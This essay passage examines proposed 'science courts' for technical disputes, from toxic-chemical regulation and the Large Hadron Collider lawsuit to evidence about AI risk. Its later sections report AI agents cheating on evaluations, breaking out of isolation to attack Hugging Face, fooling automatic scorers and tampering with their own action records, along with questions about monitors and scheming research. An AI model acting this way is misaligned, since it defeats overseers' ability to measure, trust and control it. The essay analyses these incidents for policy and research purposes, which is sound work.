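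The effect of a science court's finding depends on the default rule, which sets what people may do while a factual question remains unsettled. Delay benefits the manufacturer if a product stays on sale until an agency proves it harmful, and benefits the product's opponents and competitors if it stays off sale until the manufacturer proves it safe. OSHA's cancer policy would have required industry to prove that a safe level existed. Justice Stevens wrote that Congress had shifted the burden of proof in this way for some toxic substances, but not in the law OSHA was applying. The food law, by contrast, required the manufacturer of aspartame to show that the sweetener was safe. Two agencies could therefore accept the same inconclusive finding from a science court and do opposite things.

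A party that gains from delay can ask for a science court just to slow a decision, and then object to the judges, demand more precise claims or promise a new study. Cranor thought the regulation of toxic substances was already much too slow and that such hearings would make it slower, since they resemble the slowest procedure agencies have. Agencies had yet to assess many substances, and a long hearing on one could delay the rest because the same staff would have to prepare for it. Cranor was more open to a science court for an occasional special inquiry outside routine regulation.

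### What a hearing is worth

Cranor notes that some economists think people should choose whatever minimises the total loss from mistakes. We can judge a hearing by this standard. Suppose an official thinks a chemical has a 0.3 probability of being hazardous. A needless restriction would cause a loss of 1 and a missed hazard a loss of 9, so by the formula given earlier she should restrict the chemical whenever the probability is above 0.1. If she restricts it at once, her expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. If she permits it, her expected loss is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7.

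Suppose she can first hold a hearing that gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the chemical is hazardous. The judges will correctly call it harmless with probability 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, and wrongly call it harmless with probability 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. After a finding of "harmless", the probability of a hazard is therefore 0.075 ÷ (0.525 + 0.075) = 0.125. This is still above the 0.1 threshold for restricting the chemical, so she should restrict it whatever the judges say.

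With a hearing that is right 80 per cent of the time, a finding of "harmless" brings the probability down to about 0.097, and she can follow the judges. Her expected loss is then

0.3 × 0.2 × 9 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.68,

which is hardly better than 0.7. If the hearing is right 90 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.34, about half the loss from restricting at once.

The same hearing may be no use to a colleague who would ban the chemical only if the probability of a hazard were at least 0.9. If the hearing is right 90 per cent of the time, a finding of hazard would raise the probability only to about 0.79, and he would still permit the chemical. Before paying for a hearing, the organisers should ask officials which findings would change their decisions.

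These figures leave out the losses during the hearing. Suppose the decision will last ten years, the losses build up evenly, and the hearing takes up the first year. If the chemical is restricted during that year, the expected loss from waiting is a tenth of 0.7, or 0.07. If it is on sale, the loss is a tenth of 2.7, or 0.27. Adding nine-tenths of the loss after the hearing gives these totals, to compare with 0.70 for restricting at once:

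| How often the hearing is right | Total loss if the chemical is restricted meanwhile | Total loss if it is on sale meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.58 |

If the chemical stays on sale during the hearing, the hearing that is right 80 per cent of the time does more good than harm only if it ends within about five weeks. The one that is right 90 per cent of the time is worth holding if it ends within about eighteen months. If the chemical is restricted during the hearing, both hearings reduce the loss however long they take, but the less accurate one reduces it so little that the cost of the hearing could easily outweigh the gain.

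Nobody has measured how often a science court would be right. The debate experiments with human judges are a poor guide, because those judges mostly faced questions with known answers. The example assumes that officials can undo a mistake when the hearing ends. If the chemical stays in the soil for decades, a year of sales could do far more than a tenth of the total harm.

### Fixing the default and the deadline

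Officials can avoid much of this loss if they decide before the hearing when it must end and what people may do until then. In the example, the official should restrict the chemical during the hearing, because the probability of a hazard is already above her threshold. A temporary rule can also be milder than a ban. Stevens suggested that OSHA could set a less strict limit for benzene, require medical tests for workers exposed to levels below that limit, and use the results to check whether it was low enough.

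A deadline may give one side a reason to stall, depending on what happens when time runs out. The manufacturer gains from an unfinished hearing if the chemical automatically goes back on sale, and its opponents gain if a permanent ban takes effect. The judges can remove most of this incentive by reporting on the agreed date with whatever evidence they have and naming any side that failed to produce data it had promised.

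Field would also let an agency or a court review the findings, as the commissioner reviewed those of the aspartame board. But a review gives the parties another chance to delay, so it should have its own deadline.

Officials can't always choose what happens by default while a technical dispute remains unsettled. After the benzene decision, OSHA could not simply presume that every exposure to a cancer-causing substance was unsafe. If the law leaves a product on sale until an agency proves harm, only the legislature may be able to change that. The choice of default also depends on values, because somebody has to bear the risk or the expense until the dispute is settled. If officials choose the default openly at the start, the side it favours cannot later present it as a finding of the science court.

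### The lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider

When the dispute is about an experiment, waiting for better evidence may not help, because the experiment may be the only way to get it. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets in which physicists smash particles together at very high energies. In March 2008, a few months before it started up, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. They claimed the collisions might create a black hole or another exotic object that would destroy the earth.

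The court never considered whether the plaintiffs were right. They had relied on a law that requires an environmental study before any "major Federal action". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, Gillmor (2008) found that the United States had paid $531 million towards the collider, less than a tenth of its cost, and had no vote on how CERN ran it. She ruled that this was not a major federal action and that she therefore had no jurisdiction. She acknowledged that scientists disagreed about the collider, but wrote that Congress had not passed the law to bring that debate into federal court.

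Wagner appealed and lost again. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that he had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm", when the law required a credible threat. CERN was not properly a party to the case, so a ruling in Wagner's favour would not have stopped the collider.

A science court might have helped with the first of these problems, because whether the threat was credible was largely a scientific question. A published finding would have given the judges a better basis for deciding it than one man's fears or CERN's assurances, but it would not have given an American court power over a European laboratory. Congress and CERN's twenty member states, which paid for the collider and controlled it, were best placed to use a finding. They could have asked for a hearing before they committed the money, when stopping or changing the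 project would have been cheaper.

### When nearly all the experts have a stake

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the law professor Johnson (2017) explains why judges would have found CERN's collider hard to assess even if they had the power to stop it. By CERN's account, half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. All five members of the group that reviewed the collider's safety in 2008 worked in CERN's theory division. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, wrote the main paper behind the group's report with Steven Giddings, who was expecting to take up a visiting position at CERN.

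Kantrowitz designed his procedure for experts who have taken sides, so it suits the collider dispute fairly well. The main paper relied partly on white dwarfs, which are small, very dense stars. Particles from space strike them with more energy than the collider can produce. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, certain old white dwarfs that astronomers can see should no longer exist. An astronomer with no plans to use the collider could judge that evidence. A critic could also have insisted on full answers at a hearing. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that the danger could not be ruled out, and Johnson reports that Giddings and Mangano replied to only some of his points before the collider started.

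Johnson also notes that the safety argument kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, others showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. CERN then argued that any small black hole would quickly evaporate, which nobody had observed, and it stopped relying on this argument after a leading theorist questioned it. The argument from white dwarfs came next. Some of the remaining uncertainty was about physics that the collider might reveal. According to Giddings and Mangano, a stable black hole would take billions of years to become a threat if space and time have nine or more dimensions, but perhaps only 300,000 years if they have five. Judges could have stated what follows from each assumption, as they would for the saccharin estimate.

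Another difficulty is that an extremely small estimate of risk may be wrong. Mangano said that if dangerous black holes were possible, the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there is one chance in 100 that the reasoning behind this number contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it does. The overall risk is then about one in 100 million, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Johnson takes his error rates from journals in medicine and the life sciences, which may be a poor guide to physics. But the physicists had made a serious mistake with the collider itself, when one of its magnets burst in a 2007 test because of a simple design error that four engineering reviews had missed.

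CERN preferred not to discuss probabilities. Its chief science officer said officials were told to describe the chance of a disaster as zero, not as very small. Even a small probability can be made to sound alarming. When Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, said the risk was no more than one in 50 million, a critic could have multiplied this by the world's population of about 6.7 billion and announced an expected 134 deaths. But Rees had given an upper limit, and he later told a CERN physicist that he had never made an estimate. A science court that publishes an upper limit should say that the true risk may be far smaller.

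Johnson suggests that judges examine the scientists as well as their calculations, asking who has a career at stake and how many disputable choices the safety argument requires. Judges can also compare what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say about other risks. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, warned that financial experts had neglected unlikely events and had conflicts of interest, but she trusted physicists about the collider. She admitted she did not quite know how to deal with the limits of relying on experts.

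Johnson's questions can help a judge decide how much to trust an assessment, but not whether it is correct. People with a large stake in an experiment may still be right that it is safe, and Randall may have had better evidence about black holes than bankers had about their loans. The questions are most useful for deciding when an experiment needs an outside review. Somebody must then check the physics, and Johnson says little about how an ordinary judge would do that.

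In this case, there would have been time for a hearing without delaying the research. Soon after the collider started up in 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 of its magnet units, and the collider was not ready to run again until November 2009.

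## Which disputes over evidence of AI risk could it settle?

The dispute over the Large Hadron Collider was about one question, whether the machine could destroy the earth. Arguments about AI risk often mix several disagreements. Two experts may measure an AI system's abilities differently, explain its behaviour differently and expect different things of later systems. A science court could settle some of these disagreements, but its organisers would first need to know why each one remains unresolved.

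### How much of the disagreement is about facts?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The researchers used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, sort these into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and find where optimists' premises contradicted pessimists'. They counted a disagreement as a root if it did not follow from another one.

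In the debate over whether AI threatens humanity's existence, about 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts and 11 per cent about values. In the debate over jobs, only 7.5 per cent were about current facts. In the first debate, for example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people overstate the dangers, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a superintelligent system under control permanently. They agree about the present state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

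A science court that heard only claims about the present would therefore leave out about four-fifths of the disagreement over extinction. A court could cover somewhat more by also hearing claims about causes that researchers can already test, such as whether an impossible task makes an AI agent more likely to break its rules. Researchers can't yet test whether a network of friendly AI systems would restrain a hostile superintelligence.

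These percentages are rough. Podcast guests speak more loosely than witnesses would, and most of the pairs never spoke to each other, so some of the contradictions might disappear in conversation, as they did in Mazur's trials. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that does not show that the models sorted the disagreements correctly. The percentages also weight every disagreement equally, although a regulator's decision may depend on a single fact.

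Some disputes are mainly about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, told Fridman that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman is wary of them because he thinks human company is better. Koçak and colleagues point out that he does not dispute the reductions in loneliness Kuyda reports. Judges could list those reductions as common ground but could not say whether an artificial friend is a good substitute for a human one.

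### A score that depends on how testers count cheating

Other disputes stay open because people use the same name for different measurements. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

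On METR's standard test setup, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it counted such attempts:

| How METR counted an attempt with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
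|---|---|---|
| As a failure, which is its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given, because the tasks cannot reliably measure so long a horizon |

Suppose a model attempts tasks of a certain length ten times. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the testers exclude the cheating attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The scoring rule therefore determines whether the model's time horizon is below, at or above the length of those tasks.

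Someone trying to reassure the public could quote 11.3 hours, which Transformer describes as roughly on par with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while someone trying to alarm people could quote 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A referee could end that argument quickly by making each side state the counting rule behind its figure, since both sides could accept all three figures once each was given with its rule. METR had already done most of this by publishing the three figures and warning that none was a robust measurement.

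Clear wording would still leave open how well the model could do these tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate its ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success may overestimate its ability, because finding a hidden answer does not show that the model could have worked it out. To find out, the testers could close the loopholes and run the tasks again with several sets of instructions, since METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

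A regulator may care less about the time horizon than about METR's other conclusions, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and that it fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. Because the time horizon was so uncertain, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An opposing case manager would want to examine those scores and ask how a model could pass the tests and still fall short of "Critical", which would be a better use of a hearing than choosing among three estimates of the time horizon.

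### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

Many people worry that AI could help someone without training make a biological weapon. They call this help uplift, meaning how much access to an AI system improves a person's success at a task compared with the other tools available. Models do well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also requires practical skill, and until recently there was little evidence about whether AI helps with that.

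*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 participants could use the internet and the leading AI models, while the other 76 could use only the internet. They all worked without a teacher on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

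Suppose a science court hears the claim "AI access raises novices' success in the laboratory." One case manager represents biosecurity researchers who think AI has made the danger worse, and the other represents scientists who think people exaggerate it. Like "Saccharin causes cancer", this claim is too vague to judge, because it does not say which AI models or novices it means, what counts as success or how large the effect is. The biosecurity researchers might replace it with four claims:

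| Claim | What happens to it | Where it goes in the report |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2025 trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core tasks. | The sceptics accept it. | Unchallenged statements |
| The AI models of mid-2025 made novices more likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. | The sceptics challenge it. | Findings, as probable but not established |
| Those models at least doubled novices' chances. | The sceptics challenge it. | Findings, as unlikely but possible |
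| The best models now available make novices more likely to succeed. | The sceptics challenge it, and the trial cannot settle it. | Questions without an answer, with suggested research |

The sceptics would be wrong to treat the accepted claim as proof that AI does not help. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have done better than the group without it. The data are consistent with AI doing anything from cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. At the rates they found, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

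To support the second claim, the biosecurity researchers would point to the results short of final success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked in the study. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under their statistical model, the probability of any benefit was about 85 per cent.

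The sceptics could reply that the researchers chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The difference in growing cells was statistically significant only among people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The researchers also tested four tasks separately, which raises the same problem as the 18 measures in the power-line dispute. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent. Heavy users of AI were also no more successful at growing cells than light users, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

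The criticisms are fair, but the results still make a modest benefit more likely than not. The judges could publish the 85 per cent figure with the sceptics' objections to the method. They could also use the interval to estimate the probability that AI doubled novices' chances, which is about 13 per cent assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. That estimate offers some reassurance about the models of 2025 to an official who would act only on a large effect.

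She has much less evidence about later models. During the trial, two companies released newer models, but participants had one for only about two weeks and the other for a few days. AI companies have since released others, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and people have had more practice with them. In the trial, 40 per cent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

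The fourth claim therefore needs a trial with current models, which the two case managers could design together as an adversarial collaboration. They would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in completion of the core tasks, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They could use fewer people if they gave them more time, because more would finish. They would need to agree beforehand on which tasks count and how large an uplift would matter. Otherwise the sceptics could dismiss a small benefit as unimportant, and the biosecurity researchers could dismiss a null result on the grounds that the trial was too small.

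Even a perfect trial would not show how likely an attack is. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The added danger from uplift in these tasks depends on how often attackers fail at the other stages, and the judges would have to say that the trial did not measure those failure rates.

### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

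Sometimes both sides agree on what an AI system did but explain it differently. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve hidden text. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they found ways to communicate with each other and get online, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

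OpenAI gave its explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings from six days at OpenAI in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

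The reports emphasise different immediate aims for the agents. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers mattered less. But OpenAI also reports that many agents kept attacking after they had the hidden text, which brings its account closer to METR's. In their written reasoning, these agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the text, although OpenAI's version of the scorer did not.

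A science court could settle most of what remains in dispute. The two sides could agree on a definition of each aim, draw a random sample of the records and have people from both sides classify them independently. The answer would be useful to other companies because hiding the answers to a test would do little to stop an agent that is looking for a way to fool the scorer.

The records make it hard to defend the claim, made by some commentators, that the agents simply did what they were told. OpenAI told each agent to use one particular weakness in the software and warned that it would fail if it used another method. Agents that joined the attack often recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. A weaker version of the claim may still be right. Once agents reached the message board, they received requests from other agents and may have treated these as instructions.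 A researcher also told METR's team that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in some situations.

The harder question is why the agents kept going when they could not solve their tasks properly. OpenAI gives several causes, including these:

- **Impossible tasks.** Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from this group.
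- **Training.** Complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training had rewarded them.
- **Missing safeguards.** OpenAI had not applied the protections that it uses in its public products. In later tests, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT.

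All of these causes may have contributed, so judges should ask how much each one matters rather than choose one. Testers could give the same model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without other agents to talk to, and count how often it breaks the rules. If it breaks them almost only on impossible tasks, removing those tasks or giving agents a safe way to stop might prevent most of the problem. If it also breaks them on solvable tasks, the training is a more likely cause.

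Cross-examination could also clarify some of OpenAI's claims. The company says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But during the investigation it had improved its monitoring specifically for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. An opponent should ask whether the monitor would have done as well before those improvements, how many false alarms it raises, and whether it catches misbehaviour its designers have not seen.

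The available records cannot settle every dispute. OpenAI had locked away the main model after the incident, so METR's team could not run it. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The records were too long for the team of three to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The team found that the model's analysis was often unreliable, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. Agents had tampered with entries in about 7 per cent of the records, though every case the team found was a small test.

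Judges would need to recommend further experiments on the model, and outsiders would need permission to run them. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends which information developers should keep for investigators.

The two sides should also agree in advance on how to interpret later results. The blogger ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, passes on the prediction that developers will fix each new form of cheating as models improve, as they fixed simpler ones. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour might be a reason for more concern, because models may have learned to avoid detection. Both sides could therefore claim that less cheating proved them right. A better test would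 compare how often a model cheats with and without obvious signs of monitoring. If developers have fixed the problem, cheating should be rare in both conditions.

### Do AI systems scheme?

Some researchers fear that an AI system might scheme, which means pursuing its own aims while pretending to cooperate. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan or been pointing out water and a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that the trainers had prompted many of the signs.

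Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on scheming often has the same weaknesses: researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, omit control conditions, lack a clear theory of what scheming is, and describe models as if they had intentions. A model that lies after being told to pursue a goal above all else may be following that instruction or playing a role it suggests.

Whether an AI model schemes is a good subject for judges from neighbouring fields, because psychologists and specialists in animal behaviour have long experience with mistakes in inferring motives from behaviour. "This model schemes" is too vague to judge, but they could judge whether a model disables its monitoring software more often after reading that the software will prevent it from finishing its task than after reading an equally long message about something else. If it does, the two sides may still disagree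 about whether to call the behaviour scheming, but they will know what causes it.

The attack on Hugging Face answers some of the critique. Nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into it, and it is much more than an anecdote, because hundreds of them took part. It is weaker evidence of scheming in the full sense, because the agents were cheating on a test, which does not show that they had long-term aims of their own. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's records showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, but in the cases METR's team examined, the written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, not deceiving people.

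The investigation also shows why the critics' advice is still worth following. METR's team warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, which selected many of the examples, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records it read, so it might have made their deception look more innocent or their teamwork more impressive than it was. At a hearing, each side should be able to choose its own examples, and the judges should also see a random sample.

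### Forecasts

Evidence about present models may do little to settle arguments over the distant future. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, and published the results the next year as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group, all experts on AI or on catastrophic risks, gave AI a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave it a 0.12 per cent chance. After weeks of debate, neither group had moved much towards the other.

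The organisers also asked participants which events before 2030 would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' answers implied that learning the outcome would narrow the twenty-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

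Probability theory helps to explain why evidence may not bring such groups together. Suppose testers discover something that both groups agree is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The concerned group should then raise its estimate from 20 to about 71 per cent, and the sceptics should raise theirs from 0.12 to about 1.2 per cent. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 70, even though they agree about the new evidence. To bring the sceptics up to the concerned group's original 20 per cent, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't.

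A science court should therefore not try to rule on the chance of extinction by 2100. A panel could publish a number, but nobody could check it in time to be useful, and it might depend more on who the judges were than on the evidence. Experts can be badly wrong even about what will happen over a single summer. Before the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the people with AI and 12 per cent of those without it would complete the core tasks. Fewer than 7 per cent of each group did, and the group with AI did slightly worse.

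Checking forecasts of technical progress doesn't settle the argument about risk either. In a separate tournament in 2022, the institute asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The typical expert answered 2030 and the typical competition forecaster 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics, which is some reason to doubt their other predictions about AI. But a system can improve faster than expected and still be safe, so we can't work out from this result how much to raise their 0.12 per cent estimate.

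A hearing can be useful when a forecast comes due and the two sides disagree about whether the predicted event has happened. The Hugging Face agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems and used computing resources that nobody had given them. Someone might say that this showed an ability to acquire resources, while a sceptic might answer that the agents had not copied themselves or avoided being shut down. Judges could settle much of this dispute because it concerns a recorded event. Their task would be easier if the forecasters had specified beforehand which resources count, how long an agent must keep them, and whether it must do so without human help.

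## What would a science court for AI need, and what exists already?

A panel judging whether an AI agent had acquired resources would need the agent's records and a procedure that both sides had accepted. Since the 1980s, a few people have suggested panels of this kind for advanced technology, mostly without working out how they would run.

Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, took up Kantrowitz's idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He expected molecular machines and advanced artificial intelligence to raise technical disputes that governments had to get right, and he proposed hearings that he called fact forums. Each side would list its main factual claims in order of importance. A referee would start with the claims at the top of each list and look for wording that both sides could accept. A technical panel would then write an opinion on whatever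 remained in dispute. Apart from the ranking, Drexler's procedure is much like the task force's.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, suggested "impartial juries of non-peers", meaning scientists from outside the field whose only job would be to evaluate the evidence for a particular claim. He reasoned that AI safety researchers have biases too. The suggestion takes up one sentence, and he did not say who would choose the jurors or whether anyone would argue the other side. It also fits badly with his complaint elsewhere in the survey that psychologists and web developers comment on AI safety without any training in it. Outsiders might still judge well if opposing experts explained the evidence to them, but he did not propose this.

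As of the end of 2026, nobody appears to have published a detailed design for a science court on AI. A proposal in Lawfare for courts inside AI laboratories sounds similar, but those courts would interpret the open-ended rules that models have to follow rather than settle disputed facts.

### The quarrel over Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5, its most capable public model, days after the launch. Anthropic denied that the technique the government had flagged was dangerous. It said that rival models could do the same, and that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, described the dispute in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She did not take sides, but complained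 that there was "no neutral way to settle it".

A science court could have heard part of this dispute. Testers can measure how often the technique works on Fable 5, and whether it works as often on rival models. If it does, withdrawing Fable 5 alone protects people very little, though officials might then restrict the other models too. The judges would have declined to rule on whether Fable 5 is too dangerous to sell, because that is a value judgement. Even the two measurable claims would be difficult to hear, for reasons that apply to most disputes about AI.

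### Access to models and company data

The judges could not assess either claim unless somebody independent could run the models. Ordinary courts can order people to hand over evidence, but they have accepted limited access to computer systems. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) discusses *State v. Loomis*, in which a Wisconsin court sentencing a man used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit more crimes. He could not find out how the program calculated his risk. The state's supreme court held that he had received due process because he could challenge the scores and the information behind them, and because earlier studies had found the program reasonably accurate. But it required future reports containing such a score to warn judges that the method was secret. In a case about Chinook, software that Canadian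 immigration officers use to process applications, the court did not grant access to the spreadsheets or the officers' working notes.

Access to a model's inputs and outputs might be enough to measure how often a technique works, but it would not show why the model behaves as it does, which can depend on its training. METR's team could not settle that question about the Hugging Face attack, even with 1,300 records.

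The records may not exist, and a right to see documents is of little use if companies can avoid creating them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in a lawsuit. They also note that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. They therefore want laws that make developers record their risk assessments and report serious incidents, with a full version for the authorities and an edited one for the public.

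A science court would need less to test a finished model. The company could protect its trade secrets by keeping the model on its own computers. The case managers for the company and its opponent would each submit half the tests, and a neutral technician would run them and give both sides the same results.

### Dangerous information in a public hearing

A public hearing on Fable 5 might teach the audience how to use the technique. A science court could adapt the procedure in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) for deciding what researchers may withhold. The procedure requires a committee of at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. They sign a form stating who could misuse the information and how, how much harm this might do, whether editing or controlled access would be enough, what they have decided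 to restrict, and when they will reconsider. The form is meant to stop people from using danger as an excuse to withhold information selectively.

In a science court, the referee should take the lead researcher's place in deciding what stays hidden, because a case manager should not help make that decision about his own evidence. The opposing case manager would have to see the withheld material in a closed session, or nobody could challenge it. The judges could then publish the result without the method. For example, they might report that the technique worked in 60 of 100 attempts on Fable 5 and 55 of 100 on a rival model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Readers would have to trust the judges about the withheld material, which is a loss because the founders of the science court wanted experts to answer in public. But more people would see the evidence than in June, when, by Anthropic's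 account, even the company had seen almost none of it.

### Judges without a stake in the answer

AI companies employ or fund many of the people who understand their models best. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a large majority of the computer science professors examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or received funding from one. If four in five candidates had such ties, fewer than one in a hundred randomly chosen panels of three would have no members with them.

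People do not always disclose these ties. In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching rules. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the seventeen, including a vice-president of Meta and several founders of AI companies, had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. A note was later added that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not identify those affiliations. The article's argument may still be sound, but a judge with undisclosed ties would give the losing side an easy reason to reject the finding.

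A science court could simply ban such ties. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Create AI Task Force for US Courts* describes a 2026 proposal for a 15-member group to study the use of AI in the justice system. The group's 11 members from outside the federal government could have no ties to AI companies. A science court could adopt this rule more easily than most bodies because it would look for judges in neighbouring fields anyway. A microbiologist or an accident investigator is less likely than a computer scientist to depend on an AI laboratory for a grant or a future job.

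The rule should also cover researchers whose salaries come from donors worried about AI, because they have a reason to find danger. Yampolskiy acknowledged that he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished.

### Why the stronger side would take part

Mazur found that the side winning a policy fight usually has to be pressured into a hearing. In AI, that side is often the company, because it can keep selling a model while experts argue. In the Fable 5 dispute, it was the government, which had already cut off access and had little to gain by showing its evidence.

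Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an incentive that might work on companies. Developers could choose to be overseen by a government-authorised private body. If that body confirmed that a developer had taken enough care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers did with its models. Several such bodies would compete, and Ball includes safeguards to stop them from competing to be the most lenient.

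For a science court, the protection should depend on what the company discloses, not on whether it wins. A company that handed over its data and answered every question could keep the protection even if the judges found against it, as long as it then acted on the finding. If the protection depended on winning, the company would have a reason to hide evidence that might make it lose. People harmed by misuse would lose some of their right to sue, so a legislature would have to decide whether better evidence justified that loss.

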